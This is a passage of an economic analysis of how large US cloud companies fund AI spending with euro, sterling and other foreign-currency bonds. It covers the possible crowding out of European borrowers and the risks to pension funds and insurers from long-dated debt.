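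### Investors who want AI-related debt

Nicolas Forest, chief investment officer at the fund manager Candriam, told Reuters that he was buying hyperscalers' euro bonds to increase his exposure to technology. He had few alternatives because, according to Duquerroy and colleagues, technology companies' share of euro-area bond indexes is about a third of their share in comparable US indexes. Forest's explanation deserves more weight than a banker's because he was investing his clients' money, whereas a banker earns a fee on the sale.

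Reuters also reports that investors wanted to hold fewer US dollar assets because of geopolitical tensions and uncertainty about American policy. A euro bond from Amazon lets these investors lend to a large American company without risking a loss if the dollar falls.

This demand is a reason to borrow abroad only if it gives the companies better terms or larger sales than they could get at home. It did make several sales larger. Alphabet raised more than it had planned in Australia, and Amazon did so in Swiss francs and pounds. In Hong Kong and Singapore, the banks cut the spreads on Alphabet's bonds by 20 to 30 basis points during the sale, 金融界 reports, although such cuts are normal.

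Forest and other investors seem to have wanted technology bonds as part of a varied portfolio, at the right price. If foreign investors had badly wanted AI-related debt for its own sake, they should have accepted narrow spreads. But Meta had to offer a clearly higher premium than its peers to attract its record orders, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026), and Alphabet paid much more in euros in November than in May. Funds that buy technology bonds for variety may also soon have enough of them.

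A company's first bond sale in a currency did not always draw heavy demand. Orders ranged from about 1.8 times the amount sold for Alphabet's Singapore-dollar bonds to 5.9 times for Meta's euro bonds.

### Why Microsoft and Oracle have not followed

Microsoft and Oracle do not appear to have sold any foreign-currency bonds in 2025 or 2026, although Microsoft still has some old euro bonds. Meta had never sold a bond outside the United States before November 2026.

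Foreign income makes foreign debt safer, but it does not seem to be enough to make a company borrow abroad. If matching the two were the main reason, Microsoft should have been among the first to do so, because about 49% of its revenue in the year to June 2025 came from outside the United States. That is nearly the same as Alphabet's 51% in 2024 and well above Amazon's 31%. Meta also earns more than half of its revenue abroad, and it had large European sales for years before it first borrowed in euros.

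The amount a company needs to borrow is a better guide to whether it borrows in other currencies. Microsoft returned to the dollar market only in October, and American investors could still buy much more of its debt. Alphabet and Amazon each sold more than $95 billion of bonds in 2026. Meta, which was in between, sold $40 billion of dollar bonds during the year. It sold the last $15 billion at much wider spreads than before and turned to euros the next day.

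Oracle also borrowed heavily and paid far more than the others to borrow in dollars, so it had a strong reason to look for new lenders. Its BBB- rating probably makes foreign sales harder, because it would put off the insurers and pension funds that buy the longest bonds, and a fund limited to investment-grade bonds might have to sell Oracle's after a single downgrade. Five companies are too few to prove a rule, and Oracle may have had other reasons to stay in the dollar market. But the two that borrowed most widely abroad both had high credit ratings and needed more money than they wanted to raise in dollars alone.

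## Effects on other borrowers and on investors

When the hyperscalers sell bonds in foreign markets, they compete with companies that have always borrowed there. A French utility may sell most of its bonds in euros, and the pension funds that buy them can now lend to Amazon instead. Economists call it crowding out if the hyperscalers' borrowing raises other companies' costs or takes away their buyers. Staff at the European Central Bank looked for crowding out in the summer of 2026 and found little, but by November they were more concerned about the investors who had bought the bonds.

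### How large the hyperscalers are in euros

On 31 August, Duquerroy and colleagues put the hyperscalers' outstanding euro bonds at about €40 billion. Alphabet and Amazon had sold €36.75 billion of that since April 2025, and most of the rest is presumably old Microsoft debt.

| Measure | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|
| Euro corporate bonds in the main indexes | slightly over 1% |
| New euro bonds from non-financial companies | almost 10% |
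| Growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds, year to March 2026 | 15% |

The first share is small because the indexes contain bonds that companies have sold over many years. The second implies that non-financial companies sold about €240 billion of euro bonds in 2026 up to late August, including €23.5 billion from Amazon and Alphabet. The third is the highest because it measures growth after repayments. A company that sells €1 billion of bonds to replace €1 billion of maturing ones adds nothing to investors' holdings. The hyperscalers had few euro bonds to repay, so their sales mostly added to those holdings.

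The 15% is also mildly reassuring for European companies. For every euro that investors added to hyperscalers' bonds, they added almost six to other borrowers' bonds. The total they had to invest was clearly not fixed, though they might have added more to other borrowers' bonds without the hyperscalers.

These shares have grown since Alphabet and Meta sold €15 billion of bonds in November. The sales increased the €40 billion by more than a third and probably brought the hyperscalers to about 1.5% of the indexes. European investors have also lent to them in pounds and Swiss francs. Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* (2026) counts $48 billion of hyperscaler bonds in European currencies by early October, more than three times the total for 2025. The November sales bring the total to about $65 billion.

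### Three ways to crowd out other companies

Duquerroy and colleagues describe three ways the hyperscalers could raise other borrowers' costs. One is by adding to the supply of bonds. Suppose Amazon pays 100 basis points over swaps for ten years and a French company with the same rating pays 80. If Amazon has to offer 120 at its next sale, some investors will no longer lend to the French company at 80, although its business has not changed. This can happen before Amazon sells anything, because investors who expect wider spreads next month have a reason to wait. Companies with much lower ratings, or that sell only short bonds, compete with Amazon less directly.

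Hyperscalers' borrowing can also affect other borrowers because investors have limited room in their portfolios. A life insurer that wants €100 million of Amazon's 2064 bonds but has no new money to invest must sell something else, perhaps the bonds of a company in an unrelated industry. In June, Canadian fund managers sold utilities' long bonds to buy Amazon's. Insurers and pension funds may also treat highly rated hyperscaler debt as a substitute for some of the safest securities, so governments and international bodies could lose buyers too.

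The third way is through index rules. If the hyperscalers' share of an index rises from 1% to 1.5%, a €10 billion fund that copies the index needs €150 million of their bonds instead of €100 million. Unless savers put in new money, the fund has to sell €50 million of other companies' bonds. That is only about 0.5% of its other holdings, but every fund that copies the index must sell the same bonds, whatever its managers think of AI.

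### What the ECB's staff found

Duquerroy and colleagues, whose data end on 20 August, found little evidence of crowding out in the euro area. Cover ratios for euro area companies' bonds were high and had barely changed during 2026. Investors had demanded wider spreads from the hyperscalers at all maturities, on news of higher AI spending and further bond sales, but spreads on other companies' bonds were stable.

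The hyperscalers' cover ratios had also begun to fall slightly around the middle of the year. The ECB's staff saw this as a return to normal after unusually strong demand. That interpretation was reasonable in August, but it looks too mild now, because Alphabet had to pay about 0.8 percentage points more in November than in May.

Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers. This is an easy way to avoid competition, but a company that waits a week risks a fall in the market in the meantime. Avoiding those days will also become harder if the hyperscalers sell bonds more often.

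Several news outlets presented the post as a warning. Arise TV's *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market* reported a warning of higher borrowing costs for companies and governments, but added that the post did not necessarily represent the ECB's official position. Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe* (2026) attributed the warning to ECB economists and began with the danger to European governments.

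Duquerroy and colleagues described both dangers as possible if the hyperscalers kept adding debt. They had not yet seen any effect on euro area government bonds, but in the United States, AI companies' demand for long-term loans had reportedly helped raise long-term real yields (yields after inflation). The post gives its authors' views rather than the ECB's.

### BNP Paribas's forecast of oversupply

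BNP Paribas was more pessimistic in September. Its credit analysts had recommended corporate bonds for three years, partly because there were too few of them. But Viktor Hjort, the bank's head of credit strategy, and his colleagues wrote that "credit is becoming oversupplied at a time when government bonds are too", according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* (2026). They expected spreads on investment-grade bonds to widen by six basis points in euros and seven in dollars by the end of 2026.

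Six basis points is a small increase. A company that sells €500 million of new bonds would pay €300,000 more interest a year on them, but no more on its existing bonds. A five-year bond that an investor already owns would lose about 0.3% of its value.

The forecast also covers other borrowers' bonds. BNP Paribas expected the hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, and the net supply of all bonds, after repayments, to reach a record $3.7 trillion. Even if the hyperscalers repaid nothing, they would account for only 11% of that. Governments and other companies would supply the rest, so they presumably account for much of the six basis points too.

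The Next Web argues that European borrowers pay the six basis points that BNP Paribas forecast. If the forecast was right, that is mostly true, because the hyperscalers make up so little of the euro indexes that a rise of 50 basis points in their own spreads would add only about 0.6 basis points to the average. But in September nobody had yet measured this cost.

BNP Paribas also has a stake in AI borrowing. It has led bond sales for Alphabet and Amazon, and in March it was one of seven banks that lent $830 million to Mistral, a French AI company. These interests would give it a reason to play down an oversupply of bonds, which makes its analysts' warning of one more credible.

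### A good week for European companies

In the same week, GlobalCapital's *Don't fear the Reverse Yankees* (2026) argued that European companies had little to fear yet from US companies borrowing in euros. Even in a very busy week, European companies attracted slightly more demand relative to the amount they sold. They sold €6.95 billion of bonds and received orders for about 3.4 times that amount, while US companies sold just over €9 billion in euros and received orders for about three times that amount.

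However, none of those American bonds seems to have come from a hyperscaler. GlobalCapital puts the hyperscalers' euro sales for the year at €23.5 billion, which is exactly what Amazon sold in March and Alphabet sold in May combined. The 3.4 figure therefore shows that European companies could sell bonds alongside other US companies, but it is weaker evidence for a week in which Amazon wants to raise €14.5 billion. European banks also found plenty of buyers in the week of Alphabet's May sale, which is a better test.

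According to GlobalCapital, French, German and Dutch investors are more conservative than other euro investors and prefer European borrowers. A fund manager with that preference will not quickly replace a Dutch company's bonds with Amazon's, so European companies have some protection that an average spread does not reflect.

BNP Paribas and GlobalCapital could both be right, because investors might well place at least as many orders as before if European companies' spreads rose from 80 basis points to 86. Matthias Reschke of JPMorgan said of the hyperscalers' bonds that "it's all a question of price", which is also true of other borrowers' bonds.

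### What cover ratios and spreads can miss

A cover ratio describes only the sales that took place. A company that expects weak demand can postpone its sale, sell fewer bonds or borrow from a bank instead. Suppose ten companies plan to sell the same amount of bonds in one week. Eight would receive orders for four times the bonds on offer and two for only 1.5 times, for an average of 3.5. If a hyperscaler's sale takes buyers from the two weaker companies and they don't sell their bonds that week, the average rises to four.

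Spreads are better evidence because they measure what borrowers pay, but crowding out can occur even when spreads are stable. Investors may have had so much new money that European companies' spreads would have narrowed without the cloud companies' borrowing. Spreads can also widen for other reasons, such as a war or a weaker economy. And because spreads are measured relative to government yields, they don't show any rise in those yields, which Amazon's sale in Canada may have caused.

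A better test would compare yields on long, highly rated bonds with yields on short, low-rated ones just before and after a hyperscaler announces an unexpected sale. Only the first group competes closely with the hyperscalers' bonds, so its yields should rise more if the hyperscalers crowd out other borrowers. Other companies' spreads widened briefly in Switzerland after Alphabet's sale in February, which is rough evidence of this kind, but the Swiss corporate market is small. A similar sale in euros might move other bonds' yields by only a basis point or two, which would be hard to distinguish from normal daily changes.

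### Higher interest rates for everyone

The Bank of England suggests in its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) that AI investment may be raising real interest rates worldwide by adding to the demand for capital. If so, governments and households with mortgages are also paying slightly more to borrow, and comparisons of corporate spreads would not show this increase.

The hyperscalers now borrow enough to make this plausible. The Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bond sales by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chip makers and data-centre operators included, AI companies are borrowing more than the British government.

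The Bank's explanation of recent gilt yields is some evidence against a large effect in Britain. The Bank attributes the rise in yields mainly to expectations of higher Bank of England rates, caused by energy prices and resilient growth. The term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for many years instead of renewing short loans, contributed less. If British pension funds had been selling large amounts of long gilts to buy hyperscalers' bonds, the term premium should have risen most. AI investment could still have raised gilt yields indirectly, because it supports growth, which may lead investors to expect higher central bank rates.

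The effect on other companies' sterling bonds could be larger. Alphabet and Amazon sold £9.75 billion in two sales, equal to about a third or more of all the senior sterling bonds that companies sold in 2025. The hyperscalers' share of new euro bonds is far smaller. The Bank reports that gilt markets worked well and that spillovers between markets were limited, but this does not show whether a British water company, for example, now pays more to borrow for 20 years. Insurers had wanted more long corporate bonds in pounds, so they may have bought Alphabet's without giving up many others.

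### Concentration in long bonds

The ECB's official warning in November was mainly about losses for investors rather than costs for other borrowers. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that AI companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations while the companies keep adding debt. Competition from cheaper AI models or worries about financing could lower these expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that, in the ECB's view, European investors could lose money directly through the AI companies' euro bonds if prices fall abruptly.

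The Review has a separate box, or short study, on these bonds, *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026). Vaz Cruz and Duquerroy worked on both the box and the August post. According to the ECB's abstract, the hyperscalers' share of long-term euro bonds has risen quickly, and the debt is concentrated in a few companies.

The large cloud companies make up about 1% of the indexes on average, but Amazon and Alphabet can make up a much larger share of the bonds that mature in 20 or 40 years, because European companies sell few of them. A pension fund that buys mostly long bonds may therefore depend on two or three American technology companies more than its managers would choose.

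The box also reports early evidence that insurers and pension funds are so far modestly overweight in hyperscalers' bonds, meaning that these bonds make up a larger share of their holdings than of the index. They may need long bonds to match the pensions they owe. The box describes it as possible that the overweight will in time leave less money for other companies. It could also expose many institutions to the same losses at once.

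### How a fall in US shares could reach euro bonds

Pension funds own bonds partly because bonds often hold their value when shares fall. According to the box, the hyperscalers' growing weight is strengthening the link between euro credit spreads and US share prices, which makes bonds less useful for this purpose. If investors lose confidence in AI, Amazon's shares and its euro bonds are likely to fall together.

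If hyperscalers' bonds fell in price, most investors would lose little on them directly. The main danger is that the fall would spread to other companies' bonds. For example, a pension fund might hold €50 million of euro corporate bonds, of which 1%, or €500,000, are hyperscalers' 19-year bonds with 5% coupons. If the yields on those bonds rise by one percentage point, the fund loses about €56,000. If the fall also scares investors away from corporate bonds in general, and yields on the fund's other bonds, which mature in five years, rise by half a point, the fund loses another €1.1 million, about 20 times as much.

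Such a fall could spread because some investors borrow to buy securities. An investment fund that loses money on shares may have to repay part of its loans quickly by selling whatever it can, including bonds unrelated to AI. The Bank of England warned that investors might sell government bonds for this reason after a severe shock. Vujčić wrote that a fall in AI-related assets would do little direct harm to euro area banks but could reach them through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

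In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices later partly recovered. Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing made the movements larger, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. This was only a partial test, because several years of disappointing AI revenue would strain markets much more than a short fall in prices.

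Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, had earlier judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the boom posed moderate risks to financial stability, although its survival depended on AI companies meeting high expectations for their earnings. The Bank of England is more worried because it says the financing has become "complex, circular and opaque". Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers invest in one another and buy one another's products, so one company's trouble can quickly reduce another's income.

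### Nineteen-year debt and chips that last a few years

Another concern is that Amazon's longest sterling bonds mature in 2045, while the chips it is buying may be obsolete within a few years. The Next Web calls the mismatch "stark". In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts, who had called the 19-year bonds a test, also raised the broader question of how much debt investors can absorb if companies keep borrowing.

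If Amazon spent the £1 billion from the 19-year bonds on servers that last five years, the servers would have to bring in about £242 million a year after running costs to cover their price and the 6.7% interest. If they brought in only £150 million a year, Amazon would recover about £620 million in present value and lose the other £380 million. It would still owe £1 billion in 2045, and by then it might have replaced the servers three times.

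It is reasonable for Amazon to borrow for longer than its servers last. With a five-year bond, it would have to repay £1 billion just as it needed to buy new servers. The 19-year bond avoids that problem but leaves more of the risk with the lenders, who must wait another 14 years for repayment after the first servers are gone. In return, Amazon pays a wider spread on its longer bonds.

However, Amazon repays its debt from its whole business, as The Next Web points out, so its lenders do not depend on the servers. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 20 times the £1 billion it must repay in 2045, so a bad investment of that size would barely affect its ability to repay.

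This answer is less convincing for the whole spending plan of $220 billion a year. AWS, the cloud division, earned 58% of Amazon's operating income in 2024. If customers wanted much less AI computing than Amazon expects, its new servers would lose value and AWS's profits would fall at the same time. The retail business would still make money, but its margins are much lower than those of AWS.

At the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal, Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund pointed out that chips and data centres may lose their value relatively quickly, while the loans that pay for them may last much longer. He said that the largest technology companies finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets. Amazon's borrowing is close to that share, with its $98 billion of bonds in 2026 equal to 45% of its planned spending for the year.

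Torsten Slok (2026) of Apollo argued that long-term lenders make the boom safer, because a pension fund that owes money in 20 years is better suited to financing a 20-year data centre than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. He also cited research that insurers tend to keep buying when prices fall, which helps steady markets. Apollo manages large sums for insurers, so it benefits if they lend more to such projects.

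Adrian and Slok are partly describing different assets. A data centre's land, building and power connections can last 20 years or more, but its chips cannot. Adrian and Slok also consider different risks. A pension fund cannot suffer a run like a bank's, so it does not have to sell its bonds at the worst moment. But holding the bonds for longer does not make the servers more profitable, and the fund still loses money if the borrower fails to repay.

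The mismatch is more dangerous when the borrower is a special purpose vehicle that owns a single data centre, because its lenders have no general claim on Amazon or Meta. They depend on the lease and on any guarantees from the hyperscaler. If the lease ended before the debt matured and no guarantee covered the remaining debt, the lenders would need a new tenant for a data centre with ageing chips. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, which include many such leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.
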